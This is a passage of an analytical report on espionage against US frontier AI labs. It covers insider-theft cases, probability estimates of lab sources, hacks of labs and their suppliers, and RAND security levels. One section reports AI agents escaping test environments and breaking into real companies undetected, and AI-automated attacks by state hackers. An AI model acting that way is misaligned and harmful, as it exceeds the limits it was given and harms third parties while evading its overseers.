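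Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's presentations to investors, which mentioned China's national AI policies, and to his late 2023 application for a government talent plan in Shanghai, in which he wrote of helping China build world-class computing infrastructure. Judge Vince Chhabria did not think this was enough to support the espionage convictions. On 20 August 2026 he threw out all seven and kept the seven for theft, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. The last upload came months before the talent application, and Business Today (2026) notes that the judge's finding concerned what Ding knew and intended during the relevant period.

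On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today reports $25,000. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

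The US government still links the case to China. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that on 19 October the State Department sanctioned Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan, along with the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three entities linked to it. The sanctions law covers anyone who takes part in or benefits from significant theft of American trade secrets, and does not require proof that a government directed the theft.

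ITIF describes a case in which a jury did find economic espionage. In April 2021, the jury convicted Xiaorong You, an engineer at Coca-Cola and then at Eastman Chemical, who stole the secrets of food-packaging coatings that companies had spent about $120 million to develop. The engineer and a Chinese partner company received millions of dollars in Chinese grants for the venture. Ding had also applied for state support, but the judge was not persuaded that he had stolen for the state.

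The judge called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That description helps Ding's defence more than it helps Google, because someone with no known training in espionage kept uploading confidential files for about 11 months and still had them when he resigned. A trained source who memorised a few facts each week would leave far fewer traces.

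### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found an audio recorder hidden behind a television in an executive conference room. The company reported it to the FBI and used its own models to help trace it. Camera footage showed Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer, near the room about six times that month, though he wasn't authorized to enter it. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, which the FBI says recorded him checking behind the television. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) bases this account on the criminal complaint and the company.

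The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him. He faces one charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese news report based on The Wall Street Journal. A judge had ordered him held as a flight risk, but he was later released on bond, according to Combs's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (25 November 2026).

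Prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with spying for a state, but they have hinted that he may have wanted to help Saudi Arabia. In a filing described in Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), they said he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. They left open whether he wanted to improve his business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, and said more serious charges might follow.

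Prosecutors also said the Saudi government paid for one-way tickets for Alfozan's wife and child, which a member of the Saudi military later rebooked. The defence replied that this man was the wife's brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem.

OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That is reassuring about copying, but a recording of executives discussing the next training run could help a rival track the company without any of those things. If the accusation is true, a product team employee who had joined only in July 2025 nearly gained access to conversations that most employees never hear. OpenAI discovered the device within days, which suggests that this kind of collection is risky for the person who tries it.

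### Allegations about Nvidia's chief executive

Nvidia designs most of the chips American labs use to train their models, and its chief executive would know a good deal about who is buying them. In late October 2026, The New York Times reported on US intelligence about an executive at a Singapore data-centre company. Investigators were looking into whether the executive had steered advanced Nvidia chips to China, according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Chief Seen As Target of Chinese Spy Plot* (2026).

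Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then reportedly acknowledged to the board that he had been intimate with a business executive. US intelligence believed the executive was gathering information for Beijing, the Times reported. Nvidia began an investigation, according to PBS News' *Nvidia investigates whether CEO Jensen Huang was targeted by Chinese spy* (2026). Huang resigned in November after 33 years in charge, according to The Spy Analyst's *NVIDIA'S $5B SPY SCANDAL* (2026).

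A Chinese government spokesperson rejected the claim on 9 November and alleged a smear campaign, according to PBS News' *China dismisses claims of spy plot involving Nvidia CEO Huang* (2026). The allegation against China rests on an intelligence assessment made public by a newspaper, which is weaker evidence than a verdict. Even if correct, the assessment would not establish what Huang said. A person in the executive's position might have learned which labs had ordered chips and when the chips would arrive. Those facts would help China estimate the size of coming training runs but would reveal little about methods or the abilities of an unreleased model.

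*Nvidia Scandal Raises New Concerns About Scale of Chinese Spying* (Martin and Heijmans, 2026) describes the affair as part of a broad Chinese effort, alleged by governments around the world, to steal commercial and technological secrets. That makes the allegation more plausible. But none of these cases publicly proves that the Chinese state has had a source inside a frontier lab. The lack of public proof is only weak evidence that no such source exists, because a successful source would not appear in court and the US government might prefer to watch a known one quietly.

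### The chance of at least one source

Some people who have worked at the labs are nonetheless confident that Chinese spies work there. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, put the chance that Chinese spies work at OpenAI and Anthropic at 90 per cent, according to an October 2026 report in the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi. This is an opinion and should not be counted alongside the court cases. A simple calculation shows why someone might hold it without knowing of any particular spy.

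Suppose n people have access to a secret, and each has an independent chance p of being compromised. The chance that a given person is not compromised is 1 − p. The chance that none of them is compromised is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one source is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Dean starts from p = 0.5 per cent, roughly the share of Soviet spies among the Manhattan Project's 1,000 most important staff. The table compares this with a rate of 0.1 per cent.

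| People with access | Chance of at least one source if p = 0.5% | Chance if p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 63% |
| 200 | 63% | 18% |
| 100 | 39% | 10% |

Among 1,000 people, Coxon's 90 per cent chance of at least one compromised person requires each person's chance of being compromised, p, to be only about 0.23 per cent, or one in 430. Dean forecasts a higher p, rising to 1 per cent in 2026, when about 2,000 people at the leading US company would have access. That implies about 20 compromised employees. Dean then expects the company to cut access to about 200 people during 2027, and to 100 by the end of that year, as AI systems take over more of the research. Security professionals polled for the forecast thought a spy or coerced person was plausible even among 200 heavily scrutinised employees.

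The weakest part of this estimate is p, the probability that any one person at the lab is a source. Nobody outside the intelligence services has measured p for AI labs, and a single wartime project is weak evidence for it. The 99 per cent chance of at least one source among 1,000 people assumes that p is known to be 0.5 per cent. If an analyst instead thinks it equally likely that p is 0.5 per cent and that China has no sources in the lab at all, the chance falls to about 50 per cent.

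The formula also assumes that each employee is compromised independently of the others, which is doubtful. One recruit may introduce another, and an intelligence service that cannot safely meet sources in California has the same problem with every employee there. If compromised employees cluster, the chance of having at least one is lower than the formula gives for the same average rate.

A source also has to get an informative report out in time. If each compromised employee has a chance q of doing so, pq replaces p in the formula. With p at 0.5 per cent and q at one in five, pq is 0.1 per cent, and the right-hand column of the table applies. At a lab where 200 people have access, the chance of a source would be 63 per cent, but the chance of a useful report would be only 18 per cent.

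There are good reasons to think q is well below one. A source on the chip-networking team may hear nothing about the results of a training run. Someone with the right access may be too frightened to report often, or may pass on a plan that managers change the following week. Dean counts only people who are actively leaking, but someone who leaks a training technique does not necessarily reveal how close the lab is to automating its research.

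The calculation still supports a modest version of the claim that China can track US labs. When hundreds of people know a fact, an intelligence service has a decent chance of recruiting one of them even if it isn't good at recruiting. Its chance of reaching a particular small group is much lower, and facts about automated research or leaders' intentions may stay within such a group.

### How the labs respond

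When p is small, the result depends almost entirely on n times p. Labs are trying both to tell fewer people and to make each person less likely to be compromised. In a lab with 1,000 informed employees and p = 0.5 per cent, cutting either number to a fifth lowers the chance of a source from 99 to 63 per cent.

OpenAI and Meta restrict physical access to parts of their workplaces. Constantin, summarising Financial Times reporting, describes turnstiles and "tented spaces" that wall off parts of OpenAI's offices, with separate access rules for public and private meeting rooms. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

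Labs have hired from counterintelligence agencies to reduce the number of compromised insiders. In August 2025, OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. It has also recruited from the CIA. Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own employees. It says it uses strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider threats.

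These measures can slow research, because researchers who cannot see each other's work may repeat mistakes or miss a useful idea. In 2025 Dean expected labs to gain more from broad access to model weights than from restricting it, at least until 2026. Restricting access would slow research less if AI systems did more of the work, because fewer people would need to know the details. There could therefore be the fewest people worth recruiting when China most wants a source.

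Companies also have trouble judging staff without government help. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts what AI security most needs. The resulting priorities include vetting adapted to sensitive AI work, though it is not among the ten they rated most important. Sharing threat information ranked second among those ten, and the paper separately calls for the government to share classified intelligence with labs. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage*, reports that some company executives complain that help from federal investigators is often one-sided.

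### Vetting and Chinese-born staff

Stricter vetting could easily turn into suspicion of everyone with a Chinese background. At a congressional hearing on 25 June 2026, John Yang of Asian Americans Advancing Justice asked for "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer". Other participants argued that broad measures against researchers of Chinese descent would damage US security (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*).

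The arithmetic supports the complaint about injustice. At Dean's starting rate, five of every 1,000 employees are compromised and 995 are innocent. A screening method that flagged 90 per cent of the compromised employees and only 5 per cent of the innocent ones would be much better than any lab is likely to have. It would still flag about 50 innocent employees along with four or five compromised ones, so roughly 11 of every 12 people flagged would be innocent. A rule based on ancestry would be far less accurate.

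Suspicion of researchers could also weaken security. A researcher who leaves an American lab because colleagues treat them as a spy still remembers how its models work. If a Chinese company then hires them, China gets an experienced engineer without having to recruit an informant.

Supporters of tougher measures reply that the danger is real and that ignoring foreign ties would be negligent. At the same hearing, David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, described a Chinese campaign that combines hacking, human sources, academic collaboration and investment. The best argument for considering ties to China is that the MSS may find it easier to pressure an employee whose parents live in China than one whose parents live in the United States, even if both are equally loyal.

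This reply justifies asking staff about specific vulnerabilities, such as threats to relatives, debts or undisclosed foreign contacts, and helping those who come under pressure, but not using birthplace as a substitute. Excluding Chinese nationals would have kept Ding out of Google, along with every honest Chinese engineer there, and would not have affected a Saudi suspect at OpenAI. In both cases the important evidence was conduct: Ding's large uploads to a personal account, and the OpenAI suspect's visits to a room without permission. A lab can monitor all its staff for such conduct, though it will still struggle to catch someone who only memorizes information and passes it on in conversation.

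## Intrusions into networks, suppliers and data centres

A human source can report only what they see and hear, but a hacker inside a company's email or chat system can read the messages of hundreds of employees, including those who would never speak to a foreign agent. Staff at frontier labs plan training runs and discuss test results in such messages. Chinese state hackers have already broken into American organisations with large security budgets, which gives some idea of whether they could break into a lab.

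### The theft of officials' email in 2023

In May and June 2023, a Chinese hacking group read the email of senior US officials, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the ambassador to Beijing, Nicholas Burns. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board found in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The compromised accounts included those of staff preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing, so the hackers may have known US plans before the meeting.

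The mailboxes were in Microsoft's cloud. When a user logs in, Microsoft's systems issue a token, a piece of data that proves who the user is, and sign it with a secret key. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had obtained a signing key from 2016 that Microsoft had meant to retire in March 2021. The hackers could use this key to make their own tokens. It should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open government and business accounts too. In March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key.

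The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security staff had written an alert for unusual mailbox access, using a log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence. Customers without the licence could not have run the same check. Microsoft usually kept its own logs for only 30 days, so the intrusion may have begun earlier than the company first thought.

The group also has a long history of targeting technology companies. Google linked it to Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign that hit Google and more than two dozen other firms. The hackers stole source code and tried to find out which engineers worked on login systems. In 2021, Storm-0558 spent months in Microsoft's corporate network after compromising the device of an engineer from a company Microsoft had bought.

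The Board called the 2023 intrusion preventable and blamed a series of avoidable errors at Microsoft, one of the world's largest technology companies. A lab that keeps its email with a cloud company depends on that company's defences as well as its own, and may have no way of noticing when the cloud company's defences fail.

### Telephone companies and long stays in technology firms

Another Chinese campaign, known as Salt Typhoon, targeted telephone companies. In November 2024 the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said the hackers had stolen customers' call records from several US companies and intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The agencies said the hackers had also copied some information that American law enforcement had requested under court orders. White House officials later counted nine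 affected companies and thought the campaign had probably run for one to two years.

The agency's director, Jen Easterly, said its analysts had first found the hackers on federal networks, before understanding the wider campaign. In January 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned a Sichuan company over the intrusions and said the company had strong ties to the MSS.

Call records show which of a lab's researchers spoke to each other and how often, but not what they said. An intelligence service could use them to work out which employees matter most to a project and then choose whom to recruit or hack. A sudden increase in calls between a lab's executives and national security officials might also be a sign that something important had happened.

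Long intrusions into technology firms are more relevant to the labs, which are similar companies. In September 2025, Google's security researchers described a campaign by suspected Chinese hackers against American law firms, software providers and other technology companies. The hackers went undetected for an average of 393 days. They hid on network equipment that ordinary security software does not monitor, and many victims no longer had the logs that would have shown how the hackers got in. The hackers often targeted specific people's email, including that of developers and system administrators.

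A lab can release several models in 393 days. An intruder who read the right mailboxes for that long would see changes of plan, failed runs and test results, and could follow a project without stealing a model. The campaign is not evidence that anyone has done this at a frontier lab, where security staff may be more alert than at an average software company.

The security company CrowdStrike thinks AI has become one of the main targets. The Washington Times (2026) reports CrowdStrike's June 2026 finding that hackers linked to China carried out more than 58 per cent of state-sponsored targeted attacks on technology companies. One group, Murky Panda, affected more than 340 US-based organisations by trying common passwords on many accounts, and Chinese hackers maintained access to some North American technology firms.

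CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and its figures cover only attacks it could observe and attribute. The 58 per cent is a share, so it does not show how many attacks succeeded or reached AI research. Still, the finding is consistent with the government inquiries, which had no commercial interest in the result.

### Intrusions and leaks at AI companies

The public record of breaches at the labs themselves is short, and most of it has no known connection to China.

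| Date | Event | What outsiders reached | Known link to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Hacker in an OpenAI staff forum | Discussions of OpenAI's technology | None |
| 2024 | Phishing emails to OpenAI employees | Nothing, according to OpenAI | Suspected Chinese group |
| March 2026 | Tampered software component at OpenAI | Possibly a certificate for signing apps | None; Google suspects North Korea |
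| March 2026 | Accidental publications by Anthropic | Draft announcement of an unreleased model, source code of a product | None; anyone could read them |
| May 2026 | Second tampered component at OpenAI | Several internal code repositories | None |
| July 2026 | Test by the security firm Hacktron | OpenAI's main internal code repository | None |
| October 2026 | Test by the security firm Cathedral | Anthropic's business systems and staff messages | None |

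In 2023, a hacker got into a forum where OpenAI employees discussed the company's technology, but not into the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Slashdot's *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets*, summarising The New York Times, reports that executives told employees that April but did not tell the public or the police, because they believed the hacker had no ties to a government. The public learned of the breach more than a year later. If the executives were right, the case shows only that a private individual could read the kind of conversation a foreign intelligence service would want. But they reached that conclusion without help from the FBI, which may have known more about foreign hackers.

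The clearest Chinese attempt to hack a lab's own staff failed. In October 2024, OpenAI disclosed that SweetSpecter, a suspected Chinese group, had posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help and sent malicious emails to employees' work and personal addresses. OpenAI said its filters had kept the emails out of work inboxes. The attempt is evidence of motive, the first step of Delaney's argument, but not of access. OpenAI began investigating after an outside tip, so it might not have recognised the campaign on its own.

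Two of the 2026 breaches came through suppliers. Almost all software contains components that outside developers write and update, and an attacker who tampers with a popular component can reach many companies at once. On 31 March hackers published infected updates to Axios, a widely used programming library, and an OpenAI system downloaded one. *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026), from the unrelated news outlet Axios, reports that the attackers could have taken a certificate that makes fake OpenAI apps look genuine, though OpenAI saw no sign that they had. Google linked the campaign to a North Korean group.

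The attack in May went further. A group called TeamPCP tampered with packages from TanStack, another supplier of programming tools, and infected two OpenAI employees' devices. SecurityWeek reports that the attackers stole credentials and could enter several internal code repositories the two employees used. OpenAI said customers' passwords were safe, but it had to replace the signing keys for its apps on Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. Thousands of companies might install the packages, so the attackers may not have been looking for OpenAI's secrets.

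Labs also give away information by mistake. In late March 2026, Fortune found draft material about Claude Mythos, then an unannounced model, among unpublished web content that Anthropic had left publicly accessible. Anthropic blamed human error and confirmed that it was testing the model. Foreign analysts could learn of Mythos almost two weeks before its system card came out. A few days later, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. That code could help competitors build a similar tool, but the draft material was more useful for tracking because it described a model that outsiders could not yet use.

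### Two tests of the labs' defences

Hacktron, which CBS News described as a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI in the summer of 2026 with the help of Anthropic's Claude. The firm dates the break-in to 25 July, while *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) dates it a month earlier. Hacktron's researchers started from OpenAI's public help forum, took over employees' accounts and reached the company's internal code repository. People familiar with the repository told The Wall Street Journal that it contained OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets". OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours of hearing about it.

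The researchers say they avoided reading anything sensitive. To prove they had access, they used an employee's coding assistant to propose a change to the code, according to Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026). They also say they could in theory have reached Slack messages and emails that employees had connected to their ChatGPT accounts. A spy trying to follow the company might have found those more useful than the code.

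In October, AI agents run by a firm called Cathedral found a way into Anthropic's systems in under 12 hours, through software that the company uses for sales, personnel and administration. Cathedral was working under an Anthropic programme that allows outsiders to look for security flaws. Four former members of the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency had founded the firm a few months earlier. Its draft report lists salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about advanced models among the material it reached, according to Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*.

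Anthropic confirmed the access but described it as limited. An Anthropic spokesperson said Cathedral had spent days failing to break into the company's own software before it turned to the suppliers' tools, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on The Washington Post. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking the programme's rules and not fully disclosing what it had done. Cathedral replied that it had minimised its access to data.

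Both companies had reasons to describe the event as they did. Cathedral sells AI security tools and has contracts with three federal agencies, while Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for The Washington Post and concluded that the problem was serious and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who thinks Chinese spies very probably work at the labs, had criticised Anthropic's reliance on ordinary commercial software when he resigned in September.

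Anthropic's reported denials cover model weights, source code and customers' conversations with Claude, but not staff messages about its models. A few of those messages could be enough to reveal what Anthropic is building. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that an unnamed Trump administration official said that if such a young company could get in, "potentially, the Chinese aren’t far behind".

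The official's inference is reasonable about getting in, but less so about staying in, since Cathedral lost its access within a day of Anthropic acting on the alerts. Cathedral also had permission to look for flaws, so its staff did not have to fear arrest, though a hacker working from China would have little reason to fear it either.

### Data centres

Data centres hold the chips labs use to train their models, and usually the model weights too. In April 2025 Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security, published a year-long study of how well companies protect these sites. Its founders, Edouard and Jeremie Harris, interviewed officials and data-centre operators and visited one site with former US special forces members.

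Researchers learned of one case in which attackers had stolen intellectual property from a leading American company's AI data centre, according to Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. In another case, attackers targeted a component whose failure would have shut down a data centre for months. The public version of the researchers' report also describes a possible attack that would cost about $20,000 and could disable a $2 billion site for six months to a year, but it omits the method.

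The report does not publicly name the company, the attacker or the stolen property in the theft case. The headline claim that every AI data centre is vulnerable to China therefore rests on the Harrises' judgement of the weaknesses they found, not on a known Chinese theft. The report warns that attackers could watch models in these data centres as well as steal them. An attacker watching a model might learn when a training run started and how well it was going.

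China has another advantage because its factories make many of the parts that data centres need. The Harrises expect China to delay deliveries of replacement parts if it believes the United States is close to superintelligence. This matters more for sabotage than for spying, but under MAIM sabotage depends on spying, since a state has to know which site to disable and when.

Gladstone also spoke to a former OpenAI researcher who described two weaknesses through which an attacker could steal model weights. Someone had reported one of them on the company's Slack, but it went unfixed for months. OpenAI said the claims appeared outdated. Other researchers told Gladstone that the labs' security had improved over the previous year but could not withstand an attack by a state.

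### No confirmed theft of model weights

Still, the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. The OpenAI and Anthropic breaches that became public in 2026 do not change this. Anthropic says Cathedral never reached its weights, and Hacktron reached code. In a June report, CrowdStrike accuses Chinese groups of stealing AI technology, but the published summary names no stolen model.

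How much this silence proves depends on how likely the public would be to hear of a theft. Let t be the chance that a theft has happened, judged before looking at the public record, and let c be the chance that a theft would have become public by now. If there was no theft, there is nothing to confirm. If there was one, it stays secret with probability 1 − c. The chance that a theft has happened, given that nobody has confirmed one, is then

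t(1 − c) / (1 − tc).

Suppose an analyst initially puts the chance of a theft, t, at 50 per cent. The lack of public reports lowers that chance to about 17 per cent if the public would hear of 80 per cent of such thefts, but only to 44 per cent if it would hear of 20 per cent.

Nobody has measured c, but the cases above suggest it is not high. Microsoft learned from a customer that hackers were in its mail service. Suspected Chinese hackers stayed in technology firms for more than a year on average. OpenAI noticed its 2023 breach but kept it from the public, and the company whose data centre Gladstone heard about remains unnamed. A government that discovers a theft may also keep quiet to protect its sources.

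The value of c should be higher for weights than for messages, because a lab that monitors its outgoing traffic has a fair chance of noticing a transfer of about two terabytes. The lack of a confirmed weight theft is therefore modest evidence that China has not copied a frontier model directly, but it is very weak evidence about whether China reads the labs' messages.

The behaviour of Chinese AI companies also suggests that they do not have the weights. Moonshot, MiniMax and the others would have had little reason to distill American models if they could run those models themselves. But the MSS might hold stolen weights without sharing them with the companies, for example to study a model's hacking abilities or to avoid revealing how it got them.

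### How AI changes hacking

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, the first large case of AI-assisted spying to become public. The targets included large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the hackers got into a few of them. Anthropic believed it was the first documented large cyberattack carried out without substantial human involvement. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese cyber spies used Claude AI to automate 90% of their attack*, the hackers had built a system that divided each operation into small technical tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude.

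Some independent security researchers disputed how new or automated the campaign was, according to *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*. Anthropic also had an interest in presenting its models as powerful. But events in 2026 weakened the sceptics' case. Hacktron's researchers had used Claude Opus 4.8 to build an attack that worked on their own copy of the forum software but not on OpenAI's, which had an extra safeguard. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 the next day, and the new model quickly found a way past the safeguard.

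Models have also broken into companies without anyone intending it. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had entered the systems of three real organisations during tests of its hacking skills. Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open. Claude got in through weak passwords and exposed entry points, and nobody detected it, according to Hiner in the newsletter The Deep View. A group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into at least five companies, Semafor reports. OpenAI learned only a week later that its agents had breached one of them, the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to Fortune (2026), which drew on the company's own investigation.

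These failures matter for espionage because they show how easily an intruder can go unnoticed, even when the intruder is software that a frontier lab is supposed to be watching. They also show that breaking into an ordinary company no longer requires a skilled team. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that hackers could use AI agents to do the work of entire teams, including searching huge quantities of stolen data (cited in Smith, 2025).

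China already had skilled hackers, so AI probably expands the scale of their operations more than their abilities. A provincial bureau that could once run a few operations at a time could attempt many, and could keep probing all of a lab's small suppliers until it breached one. It would not need an American company's permission, because it could use models with downloadable weights, many of which are Chinese. Semafor notes that hackers can easily strip the safeguards from such models, which are now nearly as capable as the best commercial ones.

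Defenders have also benefited from Mythos. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, and the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. An unnamed official told the Associated Press, in a report carried by KIRO 7, that Mythos identified weaknesses within hours when US intelligence agencies tested it on highly secure government systems. The official added that the model could not necessarily exploit those weaknesses as quickly.

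Frontier labs should benefit more than most companies, because they can search their own software for vulnerabilities with models that nobody else has yet. Anthropic's own software withstood days of attempts by Cathedral's agents, but its suppliers' software did not. Many suppliers have neither the best models nor the staff to deal with everything such models find.

Systems also remain vulnerable after a flaw is found until they receive the fix. Hacktron got into OpenAI's forum through a flaw in a component whose developers had fixed it about a year earlier, but the forum software still used the old version. Attackers now give defenders much less time to install fixes. According to a CrowdStrike report cited by Hiner, attackers try to exploit 88 per cent of known flaws within two days.

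For now, this probably helps an attacker who wants to track a lab more than one who wants to copy its models. A lab can concentrate its defences on the few places where it stores weights, but its plans and test results pass through email, chat, meeting transcripts and dozens of outside products. Better AI monitoring may shorten the time intruders spend inside, but that would hinder a thief who needs to move terabytes more than someone looking for the date of the next training run, who might need only an afternoon.

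## How well US labs protect secrets, measured against state attackers

Calling a lab's security good or bad means little without naming the attacker, because a defence that keeps out a hobbyist may do nothing against China's Ministry of State Security. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy research organisation RAND, therefore uses two matching scales, one ranking attackers by operational capacity from OC1 to OC5 and the other ranking defences by security level from SL1 to SL5.

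### Attackers and defences

| Level | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hacker | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicate, industrial spies or an insider | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
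| OC4 | Leading state's standard operation | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Leading state's top-priority operation | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The figures describe a single operation. At OC4 and OC5, attackers can also use state resources such as legal protection and access to communications networks. RAND puts insiders in OC3 even if they have little money or hacking skill, because it thinks stopping them takes about as much investment as stopping a criminal syndicate.

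A system at a given security level can probably stop attackers in the category with the same number. RAND is more cautious about the top level, saying that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

RAND estimates that the leading countries can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. China could therefore send 100 skilled people after an American lab's secrets for a year without making that lab a national priority. A lab below SL4 is exposed to operations of this kind, which China can run routinely.

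Even a lab that reached SL4 could lose its weights to repeated attempts. In Dean's security forecast, a lab meets a security level if it has a 95 per cent chance of defeating a matching attacker who tries to steal its weights within two months. If an SL4 lab faced ten OC4 attempts, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, since one obstacle may defeat them all, so the true figure could be much lower.

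### Extending the scales to insights

The 2024 report dealt with weights, which a lab can keep on a few guarded servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's scales to techniques and know-how. It kept the five attacker levels and defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, each building on the matching protections for weights.

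Insights are worth stealing because they let a country do more with its chips. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief who steals weights gets one working model, but a training method can improve every model the thief builds afterward, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

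Four properties determine how hard an insight is to protect:

- Size and complexity. One person can memorise a short idea, but a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is much harder to carry away.
- Access. Some techniques stay within a small team. Others are useless unless many engineers know them, and each additional person is another possible leak.
- Medium and location. An insight may be in code, a design document, a slide for executives or only in a researcher's memory, and each calls for a different method of theft.
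- Observability. Outsiders can sometimes infer a technique from a product's behaviour. A subtle training trick may leave no visible sign.

An insight's value to a thief also depends on how easily it transfers to other models and how soon someone will supersede or independently rediscover it.

The most valuable insights can be hard to protect. Participants in RAND's study pointed out that the idea behind the transformer, the design that modern language models are based on, is short enough to leak through an overheard phone call. A lab therefore can't protect its lead by guarding only its largest files.

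Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 attack vectors, or ways of obtaining an insight without permission, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising login credentials
- undermining the system that controls access
- bypassing that system altogether
- attacks specific to AI systems
- human intelligence
- indirect access to data or networks, including surveillance
- unauthorised physical access
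- attacks through suppliers.

Of the 44 vectors, 38 come from the earlier work on weights. The other six are new, mostly because people can talk about an insight or glimpse it on a screen.

The experts consistently treated human intelligence as the highest-priority threat. They worried about both recruited spies and employees who give something away in casual conversation or a conference talk. They judged several of the 44 vectors feasible even for an OC1 amateur, because those vectors depend more on mistakes by lab staff than on the attacker's skill.

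### What the higher levels would demand of daily work

| Level | What changes for staff |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Very little beyond ordinary company security |
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. Staff receive security training, and departing employees go through a formal exit procedure. |
| ISL3 | Documents carry sensitivity labels, and named research compartments have their own access lists. Staff may not use personal devices for research or plug in removable drives. Software looks for unusual behaviour by employees. |
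| ISL4 | The most sensitive work moves to networks with no outside connection. Staff may work remotely only from approved fixed locations, and must report relationships and follow strict rules on foreign travel. The lab reviews their publications and screens them as they leave secure areas. |
| ISL5 | Staff discuss protected insights only in approved, isolated facilities. They need government-style clearance, cannot work remotely and face travel restrictions. Nobody works in more than one of the top compartments, and some staff may live on site. |

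The central idea is to divide research into compartments. At ISL4, encryption and the operating system should separate research areas so that a spy who gets a job at the lab can reach only one. However, AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, so strict separation would slow their work.

ISL3 resembles what defence contractors and other regulated companies already do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the next two levels to fundamentally change how a lab operates. They also think security will conflict with productivity more for insights than for weights, since a lab can restrict access to a weights file without controlling every conversation.

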